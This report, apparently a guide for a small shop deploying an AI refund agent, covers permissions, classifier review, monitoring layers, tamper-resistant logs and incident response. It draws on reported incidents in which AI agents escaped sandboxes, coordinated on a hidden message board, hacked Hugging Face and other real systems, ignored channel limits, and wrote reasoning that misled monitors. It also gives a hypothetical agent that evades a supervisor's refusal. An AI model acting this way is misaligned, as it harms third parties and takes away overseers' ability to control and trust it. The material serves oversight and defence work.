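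The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than programmers protecting their own work, which may explain part of the low overall figure. It explains the decline less well, because the testers who saw the command early also had nothing of their own at risk. Anthropic was testing its own product against the people that product might replace, so an independent replication would be valuable.

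Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026 nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a standing rule to allow certain commands, and most of those rules were broad enough to let almost anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds similar habits among 290 reports about agents' handling of files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information to judge. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. The shop's approval screen should therefore show the customer, the order, the amount and earlier refunds, not just the tool's name.

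Asking for approval more often can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical safeguards. One asks a reviewer to approve five actions, and she reads each request. The other asks her to approve hundreds, and by the three-hundredth she is clicking "approve" without reading, so a malicious request gets through. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks that deliberately wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

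### Alternatives to asking every time

In Anthropic's "auto mode", a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. A fast first check flags doubtful actions, and a slower second check re-examines them. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user takes over. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the built-in default on every plan in recent versions.

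In the experiment with the paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that a person had approved, while people stopped only six that it had allowed. It did less well when Anthropic's engineers tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, missing 17% of them, though it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. In most of the misses they examined, auto mode's classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier took this as consent to overwrite the project's history.

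BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside benchmark, by researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, that found a much higher failure rate. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions it should have stopped (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones. Another model labelled the actions, with some human checking, and the test used an older version of Claude.

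The 89% and the 81% don't necessarily conflict. The paid testers' commands were obviously dangerous, whereas the benchmark varied how precisely the user had specified the task, so many of its cases probably depended on what the user had authorised. Auto mode also skips its check for edits inside the project folder. The results suggest that a classifier can replace a tired person at spotting obvious danger, but is much less reliable at working out the limits of a vague request. A written scope would help with vague requests, whether a person or a classifier reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure with auto mode.

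People can also write their own rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this, and the rules blocked less overreach than prompts for individual actions. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the rules, people had approved 133 when the agent asked, and the other 15 had run automatically. Many participants had evidently chosen "ask me" for a type of action, which postponed the decision to a moment when they were likely to say yes.

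Software can also reverse an action after checking it. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), the harness rolls back a command that the approval system blocks and returns the reason to the agent. This works well for changes to files, but it wouldn't help the shop much, because the harness can't undo an email that a customer has read.

People do seem to pay attention when the question is worth asking. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented before starting work, compared with 3% of requests for individual commands. Some of those rejections will have been about taste rather than safety, but a supervisor who reviews one plan to refund 60 customers after a faulty delivery will probably notice more than if she sees 60 separate refunds. Besides asking for simple confirmation, Amazon's agent service can hand an action back to a person, who can change the details before it runs. A supervisor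 has to read the amount of a refund to correct it from $400 to $40.

### What narrower access costs

Every restriction in the table prevents the agent from finishing some legitimate work. With a $25 limit, the $40 refund for a broken kettle has to wait for a supervisor. Suppose the agent handles 200 refunds a day and 80 exceed the limit. If the supervisor spends two minutes on each, approvals take her two hours and forty minutes a day, and judging by the figures from Claude Code, she probably won't be reading closely by the end. A $50 limit might leave her ten refunds to review, but a single mistake she never sees could then cost twice as much.

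Anthropic argues that if people must approve every action, much of the benefit disappears and they might as well do the task themselves. It also reports that customers using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. That figure doesn't establish how much the interruptions had slowed work down, because the teams that adopted auto mode may have been more productive anyway. The study of user-written rules found that agents completed most of the required actions under all the designs it tested, including the one with the most prompts. So more interruptions don't always mean less finished work, although they still take up people's time.

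Isolation also takes upkeep. Anthropic's engineers call a closed-off environment safe but "high-maintenance", because somebody has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. A small shop can't do everything the six agencies recommend, such as requiring an agent to prove cryptographically that it is running unmodified code. Wallsten and Oh Lam note that ACT, which represents app developers, was the only commenter to warn directly that guidance written for the largest companies could shut out small ones. The shop would do best to start with a separate login, a payment cap and a short list of network addresses, which most of its suppliers can probably set up.

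Tight permissions can also lead an agent to try something worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* observes that agents look for alternatives after a refusal, which helps only if the user objected to the method rather than the whole idea. At Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked it. The shop should therefore test what its agent does after a refusal, since an agent that can't issue a refund might promise one in writing instead.

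The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners accept these drawbacks. They tell organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency, to consider whether a simpler solution would work, and to widen an agent's access in stages. Anthropic released its browser agent to about a thousand subscribers before offering it to all paying users. The shop could likewise start with a limit of $25 and raise it if the supervisor approves every kettle refund for a month. But constant approval could mean that the limit is too low or that she has stopped reading the requests, so somebody else should check a sample of those refunds before the shop raises the limit.

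## Monitoring agents and detecting prohibited actions

Permissions stop only the actions somebody thought to forbid, and an agent can misuse access it needs for its job. The shop therefore has to monitor its agent as well as limit it. Practice 3 of the October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA covers this work. According to National Law Review, its first step is to define each agent's security boundary and scope of action. The shop's permission table already does part of this.

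### Five places to look

Suppose the agent is handling one refund and, without being asked, runs a script that copies 300 customer records to an outside website. Staff could look for traces in five places.

| Layer | What staff might find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The model's text | A line of reasoning about backing up the customer list | Anything the model didn't write, and whether what it wrote is true |
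| The harness's tool calls | A request to run a script, with the time and the details | What the script did once it started |
| The host, meaning the computer the agent runs on | The programs that started and the files they opened | The purpose, and anything that happened on other companies' computers |
| The network | An upload to an unfamiliar address | Actions that never leave the machine, and often which agent was responsible |
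| The accounts the agent uses | The agent's login reading 300 records in the order database | What happened to the data afterwards, and who acted if several people share the login |

The model's text, which includes the reasoning that many models write out before they act, is the easiest of these to read and probably the least reliable. Anthropic notes that models don't always put everything in that reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes that it intends to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it. OpenAI also runs activation probes, which don't depend on what the model writes because they look for patterns in its internal activity. The shop can't run these probes if it rents its model from a supplier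 and has no access to the internals.

Tool calls are a better record of what the agent tried to do, but a single call can set off a lot of other activity. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* (2026) reports an early finding by the security vendor Sysdig that about seven processes ran on the computer for every action in an agent's own log. Monitoring the host shows these processes but not why they ran. A program that reads a stored password looks much the same whether the password opens a test system or the shop's payment account. The gaps between the monitoring layers are real, but Sysdig has a reason to stress them because it sells a product that combines the layers.

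An upload to an address on the allowlist would appear in a network log but might not look suspicious. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a test in which the security company Mandiant manipulated an organisation's internal assistant into copying sensitive code to an outside account on GitHub. GitHub was an approved domain, so the destination alone would not have revealed the leak. When agents exist only briefly, staff may have a record of the traffic and still not know which agent produced it. In Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (2026), a software company's security chief gives the example of AI activity that lasts 30 seconds on a virtual machine.

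The order database and the payment company keep their own records of what the agent's accounts do, and these records are the best place to look for some failures. Mandiant also describes an accounting agent that, with no attacker involved, got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 API calls in under an hour, costing about $50,000. Each call may have been valid, in which case the clearest sign of trouble was the running total on the account.

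### The missing account layer

According to National Law Review's summary of practice 3, operators should monitor the model, harness, host and network. The opinion piece in TechRadar criticises the guidance for leaving accounts off this list. The omission is serious for a shop, because its agent probably runs on a software supplier's computers. The shop can't inspect the host or the network, and the supplier may show it only part of the model's text, but it can check what the agent's login did in the order database. A company that finds somebody else's agent on its server also has to rely on its own records, such as sign-in logs.

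The criticism is fair about the list but not about the whole document, since the guidance covers accounts elsewhere. For instance, it tells operators to limit an agent's access and revoke any credentials the agent has reached. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that the guidance also refers readers to a separate report on protecting identity tokens. The article sponsored by BeyondTrust, which Lebanon24 summarises, describes identity as the strongest part of the guidance, although the agencies rarely use the word "identity".

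The agencies wrote mainly for laboratories, whose agents in training may have few accounts to watch, but this only partly explains the omission. In one of Anthropic's incidents, described below, a model registered an account for itself and later used a stranger's credentials. Anthropic's records of the accounts it had issued would have shown nothing unusual, but the stranger's sign-in log might have.

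Account records are useful only if each agent has its own login. NIST made this point in an August blog post, according to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*. In October, NIST set out ten principles for managing agents' identities. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that under these principles, every agent is an accountable identity, separate from the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. NIST accepts that current technology doesn't yet fully meet all ten.

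Some products already do part of this. Scalzi (2026) explains in *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* that Microsoft gives each managed agent an entry in the customer's directory, with owners, sign-in logs and a risk score, so staff can connect a security alert with a particular agent and the person responsible for it. The features may require an extra licence. An agent that an employee installed without telling anyone would presumably have no entry until somebody found it.

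### Judging one action or the whole sequence

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how a limited group of its staff used a model trained for very long tasks. The company saw failures that its tests before deployment had not captured, and paused access. Earlier models had usually stopped and reported back when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* mentions a case in which the model found a way to post on public GitHub pages despite an instruction to use only Slack, a workplace messaging service. Checking each action individually could in principle have caught that post, because the instruction named the one permitted channel.

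Another case was harder to catch that way. The model took a series of steps to get past a security scanner and openly stated this aim to the user and in its reasoning. OpenAI concludes that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. A monitor should therefore check whether an action is allowed and also assess "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

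The shop could meet the same problem in a milder form. Suppose a supervisor refuses a $40 refund. The agent then issues $40 in store credit, which it is allowed to give for late deliveries, and closes the ticket with the note "no refund given". A reviewer who checked each action separately would find a permitted credit and a true sentence. Anyone who read the refusal, the credit and the note together would see that the agent had bypassed the supervisor's refusal.

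Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added monitoring of whole sequences, which it calls trajectory-level monitoring. Schmalbach, a software developer who wrote about the case, describes a monitor that reviews a session as it develops and can pause it and alert the user. OpenAI said it had not observed serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since. That is encouraging, but some circumvention could have gone undetected. Schmalbach also argues that the service the agent was trying to reach should refuse unauthorised requests. His advice would help the shop too, because if the system that issues store credit required a late-delivery record, nobody would have to spot the pattern.

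In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi praises OpenAI for taking the model offline but rejects monitoring as a medium- or long-term answer to a model that keeps trying to get round its restrictions. He expects models to get better at getting round restrictions as they improve. This seems right as advice to a developer, which can change how it trains the model. The shop can't do this, so it has to choose between monitoring the agent, narrowing its access further and not using it.

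Reviewing sequences also delays detection. Software can block a single forbidden payment before it goes out, but if a pattern takes five steps to recognise, the agent may have done damage by the fourth. It makes sense to check each irreversible action before it runs and to review the whole session as well.

### A thousand alerts for nine violations

Any monitor will sometimes flag harmless actions, and agents take so many actions that even a low rate of false alarms produces a lot of work. Research cited in the BeyondTrust article found that coding agents requested about 1.28 million commands in four weeks from about 132,000 prompts, or nearly ten per prompt.

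In an example with invented figures, a large company's agents carry out a million actions a day, 10 of which are violations. The company's monitor detects 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of all other actions.

- Real violations flagged: 90% of 10, which is 9.
- Harmless actions flagged: 0.1% of 999,990, which is about 1,000.

Staff therefore get about 1,000 alerts a day, and 9 of them matter. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the company needs about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Because more than 99% of the alerts are false, these people will probably have stopped reading closely by the end of the week.

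Now suppose a second, slower review looks only at the flagged actions. It keeps the flag on 95% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms.

- Real violations kept: 95% of 9, which is about 8.6.
- False alarms kept: 1% of 1,000, which is 10.

About 19 alerts remain, nearly half of them real, and one person can check them in just over three hours. However, the two stages together catch 85.5% of violations instead of 90%, so about ten a week go unnoticed.

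The second review does this well only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both reviews rely on the model's written reasoning, a misleading explanation could get past both, and the 95% would be far too high for the cases that matter most. The second review would be safer if it checked another source, such as the payment company's records.

A smaller operation gets fewer alerts, but the same proportion of them are false. If the shop's agent takes 2,000 actions a day and everything else stays the same, staff see two false alarms a day and a real violation about once every 50 days, so they could easily stop checking alerts before a real one appears.

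One remedy, as Practice 3 suggests, is to place "canaries" in an agent's environment to detect agents that have got outside their intended bounds. Canaries are traps that almost nothing legitimate would touch. The shop could add an invented customer to its order database. No ticket will concern her, so if the agent opens her record, it has almost certainly gone beyond its task. The shop would have to exclude its nightly backup from the alert, because the backup also opens the record. Canaries detect only agents that happen to touch one, so the shop would still need its other monitoring.

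Many security teams look for departures from normal behaviour, which is difficult when nobody knows what is normal for an agent. An agent may still be doing its task when it takes steps that the person who assigned it would never take. In a survey by the vendor Abnormal AI, reported by Help Net Security, nearly half of respondents called their organisations "not at all effective" at setting baselines for normal agent behaviour, while about two in five called them very or extremely effective.

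OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's own review system, which has several stages: activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally human responders. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* explains that the reviewing models examine reasoning and tool use, and that the investigative agents can read the full transcript before deciding whether a person needs to intervene. The checks that need the most compute run only on what remains after lighter checks have screened everything. Even so, the system increased the compute needed for the monitored activity by an estimated 20%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

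### Anthropic's searches of its own records

A company can also search old records for violations that nobody noticed at the time. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic began searching its past cybersecurity tests. These were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompts told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but that it did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that built the exercises. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look.

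Staff reviewed 141,006 runs and within a day had found three incidents, which involved six runs. The BeyondTrust article describes the same result as six incidents, so even someone who knows the source can double the count. The search also missed a batch of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic came across that batch in August, while assembling material for an independent investigation that METR was preparing, and found a fourth incident in it.

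| Model | What it did | How it treated the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into an outside system and gained administrator access | As part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name | As real, but part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then got into a security company's systems | As simulated, despite strong evidence against it |
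| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | As simulated at first; it stopped when it concluded the target was real |

The fourth incident was the earliest, in January. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the model accidentally disabled its intended target and tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test prevented it from quitting. It then attacked someone else's system, read one person's private information and stopped only when it ran out of computing budget. Anthropic is less worried by this case than by the others, largely because of the model's attempts to quit.

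The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* has the order slightly wrong, since Anthropic had found all four before the larger search. The article is more persuasive in arguing that almost no other developer could afford an investigation on this scale.

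Finding four known incidents again is a useful check, but four is a small sample for estimating how many others the search could have missed. The initial scan looked for internet access, so it might well have missed an agent that broke a rule inside Anthropic's own systems. The phrase "similar or worse severity" also does not rule out milder cases, such as the false police tip Anthropic disclosed in October.

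### Trusting what the model said

In its July post, Anthropic wrote that Claude believed the real systems were part of a simulation, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model. In September it withdrew part of this, writing that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Anthropic changed its view of Mythos 5 after several experiments. Researchers restarted the model from points midway through the incident and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued the attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of the model individual results from the incident, without the rest of the conversation. These copies were much more likely than the original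 to recognise that a system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue the task.

This doesn't establish that the model secretly knew the truth, since Anthropic's analysis of its internal activity only "weakly" suggests that its statements sometimes differed from its internal state. Even without settling that question, an investigator can learn from the case that the transcript, though an accurate record of what the model wrote, was a poor guide to whether its actions were safe.

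Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught them reliably. The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode, which doesn't see the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. A newer set of monitors that reads the model's reasoning after the fact caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the reasoning misled the monitor as it had misled Anthropic's staff in July. These were the company's own tests on cases it already knew about, so they probably overstate how well the monitors work. The results still support checking the model's text against a record that the model didn't write.

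### How quickly monitoring has to work

Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January incident, and about three to discover the earliest of the others. Neither of the two affected organisations that it managed to reach in July had noticed anything. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the test logs in real time would have helped it find the problem sooner. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so there would have been time to act.

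Some of the damage happened much faster. Mythos 5's malicious package was online for about an hour before the public software registry's security system removed it, and 15 systems installed it in that time. OpenAI's rules from August aim for an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff are then expected to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Together, these steps could take an hour, about as long as the package was online. The rules might still have worked, because the model spent a long time trying to obtain an email address before it published anything, and a monitor could have flagged those attempts.

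OpenAI has reported faster times in practice. When it replayed the Hugging Face incident through its new system, an alert reached the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. OpenAI chose the incident and had already studied it, so this was an easy test. A live case from September is more convincing. A model in training reached the internet through a misconfiguration, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

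Just over half of the respondents to Abnormal AI's survey said they typically needed at least four hours after detecting unusual behaviour to finish the investigation and repairs. The figure covers all kinds of unusual behaviour, including people's. In four hours, an agent working at the rate of the accounting agent in Mandiant's example would make 60,000 calls and run up a bill of about $200,000, so the spending limit has to take effect automatically.

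### Logs that the agent can't change

Staff can search old activity only if it was logged. The October guidance calls for time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's path, including its tool calls and reasoning. It also asks operators to keep records of actions that a control rejected. The shop could learn a good deal about its agent from forty rejected attempts to open other customers' orders, but such records are easy to discard because the actions were never carried out.

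For each action, the shop should record:

- the time, the agent's own identity, and the versions of the model and harness;
- the ticket or instruction the agent was working on, and who gave it;
- the tool call in full, with its result;
- whether a rule or a person allowed it, and which one;
- the model's text, including any reasoning the supplier makes available.

The version numbers matter because, as Sysdig notes, an agent may pick up a new skill or connection halfway through a job, so the configuration running may no longer be the one staff approved. The ticket matters because a record that the agent opened a file doesn't show whether it had a reason to.

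These records should go to a separate system as the actions happen. The harness can add entries there, but neither the agent's login nor any tool the agent can call should be able to edit or delete them. A log file in the agent's working folder is weak evidence because the agent may be able to change it. The shop should also collect records from the payment company and the order database. If the harness's log lists 40 refunds and the payment company's lists 43, someone needs to investigate the discrepancy.

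SecurityWeek mentions two incidents in which agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken monitoring. Under Practice 4, operators should prevent agents from interfering with monitors or logs, and have people and AI systems attack the monitors to find weaknesses. The practice also warns that text from an agent may contain attacks on the monitor reading it. The Vanguard USA adds that the agencies want operators to have shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering. The shop could follow this by having its payment system refuse the agent's refunds whenever the log stops receiving entries.

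Deciding how long to keep the logs is harder. A company that deleted its transcripts after 90 days could not have found in August what its model did in January. But the shop's logs contain customers' names, addresses and complaints, and a large store of them would be worth stealing. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the guidance with their privacy obligations and deletion schedules before an incident happens. The shop could reasonably keep the tool calls and account records for a year and the full conversations for less time, unless an alert gives it a reason to keep them longer. It would lose some evidence, but the remaining records would still show which orders the agent opened and whom it paid.

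## Responding to an agent incident

When a monitor flags a series of wrong refunds, the shop has to stop its agent, find out what else the agent did and decide when it can run again. The October 2026 guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA covers this work from preparation to public disclosure. It has ten practices in five stages, which the table summarises from National Law Review's account.

| Stage | Practice | What the operator does |
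|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Limits what agents can reach and builds ways to stop them quickly |
| Prepare | 2. Organisational readiness | Scores severity, holds drills and assesses risk before each start |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Watches for unexpected activity |
| Detect | 4. Secure monitors | Tests the monitors and keeps agents away from them |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Keeps and analyses logs, model state and environments |
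| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Halts agents, revokes credentials and cleans up |
| Recover | 7. Containment | Rebuilds, then tests the controls before restarting |
| Report | 8. Affected parties | Tells those whose systems the agents reached |
| Report | 9. Government | Meets legal duties and shares more voluntarily |
| Report | 10. The public | Publishes details where appropriate |

ExecutiveGov reports that these voluntary practices draw on SP 800-61r3 and on the experience of NIST's AI centre in running secure tests of advanced models. The agencies intended them mainly for laboratories but say they may also apply to deployers. A shop can skip the advice on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) because its supplier holds them. It can follow most of the rest on a smaller scale.

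Evidence comes before shutdown in the numbering, but a team that copied every log before stopping the agent would leave it free to act in the meantime. A sensible order for the shop would be:

1. Stop the agent, along with every other copy that runs on the same model and settings.
2. Revoke the credentials it used or could have reached.
3. Save the logs, the agent's memory and settings, and the state of the machine before anyone cleans up.
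4. Find out what changed outside the agent's own environment, such as payments, emails and other companies' systems.
5. Repair the damage and remove anything the agent left behind.
6. Test the limits, and restart only if they hold.

How staff carry out the first step affects the third, because pausing a machine usually preserves its contents, whereas deleting it may destroy the only record of what the agent was doing.

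### Early signs at OpenAI

OpenAI had to do all of this in July 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the breach traces the behaviour back to the spring. The company was training and testing agents in sandboxes, closed-off computers that often had no internet access. It gave the agents a shared internal package service so that they could still install software.

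Agents found that they could leave notes for one another on this service. The first known file dates from 20 April. In the first note, on 12 May, an agent asked others for a file it needed for its task. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the service became a message board. By 26 May agents had also used the service to reach the internet. Staff or monitoring software noticed something several times.

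| Date | Who noticed | What they found | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal OpenAI team | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
| 27 June | On-call responders, after an alert | A hacking test whose agents were using the package service as a message board | Advised that the test didn't need to stop |
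| 5 July | Incident responders, after the service crashed | Somebody had taken administrator control of it | Took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face | An intrusion into its production systems | Contained it and told the public |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring | Unusual requests linked to the package service | Began stopping the tests and investigating |
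| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | The same stolen credentials in both investigations | OpenAI told Hugging Face of the likely link |

The 27 June alert was probably OpenAI's best chance to prevent the breach. Agents had taken administrator control of the package service only the day before. Responders investigated and correctly identified the test involved, but let it continue, and the agents kept their access for another week. They lost it only because their own activity overloaded the service.

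The response on 5 July was much better by the standards of ordinary security work. Responders preserved the service's storage, and the next day OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker. But they treated the event as a break-in to repair. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had not yet understood what the message board implied about its agents' behaviour. Staff had seen the board twice before, so the failure was more in escalation than in detection.

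One likely reason is that each sign had an innocent explanation. Researchers could see an agent's note as a curiosity, and responders could expect suspicious network traffic from a test that told agents to hack something. OpenAI now acknowledges that agent behaviour doesn't always fit the usual safety or security categories, and that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

### The breach and its scale

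OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and later that day they set up a new message board. Over the following days they found Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, and used them together with flaws in the platform's systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took more credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

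OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, to examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Some agents assigned work to others, and some put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the group.

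These agents were running under unusual conditions, with production safeguards switched off. OpenAI later repeated the hacking test with the instructions and harness that ChatGPT's customers get, and by its own measurement the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Even that reduction could leave some attempts if enough agents are running, but the result is a good reason not to expect the same behaviour from a shop's refund agent.

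Sources disagree about when the incident began, mostly because they count different events. Wijk and colleagues start with test runs launched from 7 July, although elsewhere they say the experiments started on 8 July. OpenAI dates the agents' escape to the internet to 8 July and the compromise of Hugging Face to 11 July. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report on the technical findings, puts the earliest relevant activity on 8 May, when an agent tried to get around its lack of internet access. Investigators who searched only from 7 July would miss the first message board and the takeover of the package service in June.

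### Who can stop a run

Practice 2 covers the preparations an organisation makes before an incident. National Law Review lists severity scoring, drills, risk assessments and channels for outsiders to report problems. Hugging Face might have found a reporting channel useful if it had recognised whose agents were on its servers. One risk assessment can cover several runs, which keeps the paperwork manageable, but the organisation could then rely on an old assumption when it tests a more capable model.

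Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the agencies also call for executives to take a more personal part in decisions to pause or restart work, after hearing the risks. Executive involvement makes most sense for restarting. If the engineer on call also needed an executive's permission to stop a run, the agents could continue until an executive responded. Stopping a test by mistake usually wastes some time and computing power, so it seems safer to let the engineer stop one alone and require a senior decision to restart it.

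OpenAI is extending its incident plan with a protocol for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that conflict with what the developer or operator wanted. The protocol will list the behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. It will also name the teams that must take part and settle who can pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. If it had been in force on 27 June, a message board shared by supposedly isolated agents should have been enough for staff to escalate the case, even if nobody yet considered it a security problem.

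According to OpenAI's report, staff have to apply the 30-minute rule themselves, and software that would end a test when nobody responds is still in development. Until OpenAI finishes that software, the rule depends on people doing what the on-call responders did not do in June. CyberScoop, by contrast, reports that unresolved alerts will now pause the work automatically.

Deployers can prepare more simply. Saul (2026), who runs the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with security incidents, recommends listing every account and key an agent uses, mapping where its data goes and writing down how it can fail. He also suggests drawing up one decision tree for containment that shows what staff can isolate without stopping the business and the consequences of doing nothing. The shop's tree could be short. If only refunds are going wrong, staff block the refund tool and let the agent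 keep looking up orders. If nobody understands what the agent is doing, they shut it down and handle every ticket by hand.

In an abstract for a talk at NIST's May workshop (NIST, 2026), Saul argues that teams need to rethink each phase of incident response when "the asset under attack" is a model or an agent. Because that phrase implies an attacker, the shop should also rehearse an incident without one. For example, a supervisor could announce on a quiet morning that the agent is refunding strangers, then time how long staff take to stop it.

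### Stopping the agent and its copies

Disconnecting one machine, a common first step against malware, may not stop an agent if many copies of it are running. NIST's report on the workshop, quoted by MeriTalk, warns that response cycles designed for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI.

Participants wanted what ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* calls "authorization-scoped containment". This means basing containment on the agent's permissions, wherever it runs. The shop would cancel the agent's access to the payment company, the order database and the email system. That would stop the refunds even if the shop couldn't reach the supplier's computer running the agent.

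Under practice 6, operators automatically shut down the affected runs and pause similar agents. OpenAI's case shows why pausing similar agents matters. The agents kept their discoveries on a shared board, so stopping one agent would have left hundreds of others with everything it had learned.

The Vanguard USA reports that operators should have shutdown policies for control failures as well as for unintended activity by an agent. If the shop discovers that its $25 refund limit has failed, it should suspend refunds without waiting for the agent to overpay someone.

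OpenAI's shutdown took several stages. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by the models and disabled 311 parts of the package service that agents had used for messages. They also blocked the hacking test from running. By 23 July the company reported that it had shut down all work involving the responsible model's family and locked away the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of that model and others derived from it. It also delayed training runs for its most advanced models. But on 29 July, ten days after the first alert, it found and shut down another saved version from the same family.

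A company with many versions of a model needs a list of what is running where before it can stop them all. OpenAI is now building tools to halt tests by type of work, agent or task. The shop's list would be much shorter, but the shop might still leave out a trial copy that somebody set up in another department.

Responders have to replace both an agent's credentials and whatever issues them, and search for copies in places that other agents can read. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials on 5 July, but agents later obtained a key that could create new ones. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to make themselves administrators again. They didn't need to have kept any access of their own.

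The shop's agent is unlikely to forge anything, but it might have created a second login, an email forwarding rule or a scheduled task. Any of these could keep working if staff cancel only the login they gave it.

### Evidence when a rerun may differ

A rerun may not reproduce what an agent did, so under practice 5, operators should keep the model's weights, saved versions from training, the environment and the network logs, as far as the investigation needs them. Investigators can then restart the model from midway through the incident and run it many times, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

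The shop can't save the weights of a rented model, so on the first day it should ask its supplier to keep that version available and preserve the supplier's own logs. Otherwise, a routine update could remove the model before anyone has tested it. Staff should also export the instructions, tool descriptions and stored memory the agent was using, since these may have changed by the time an outside investigator asks for them.

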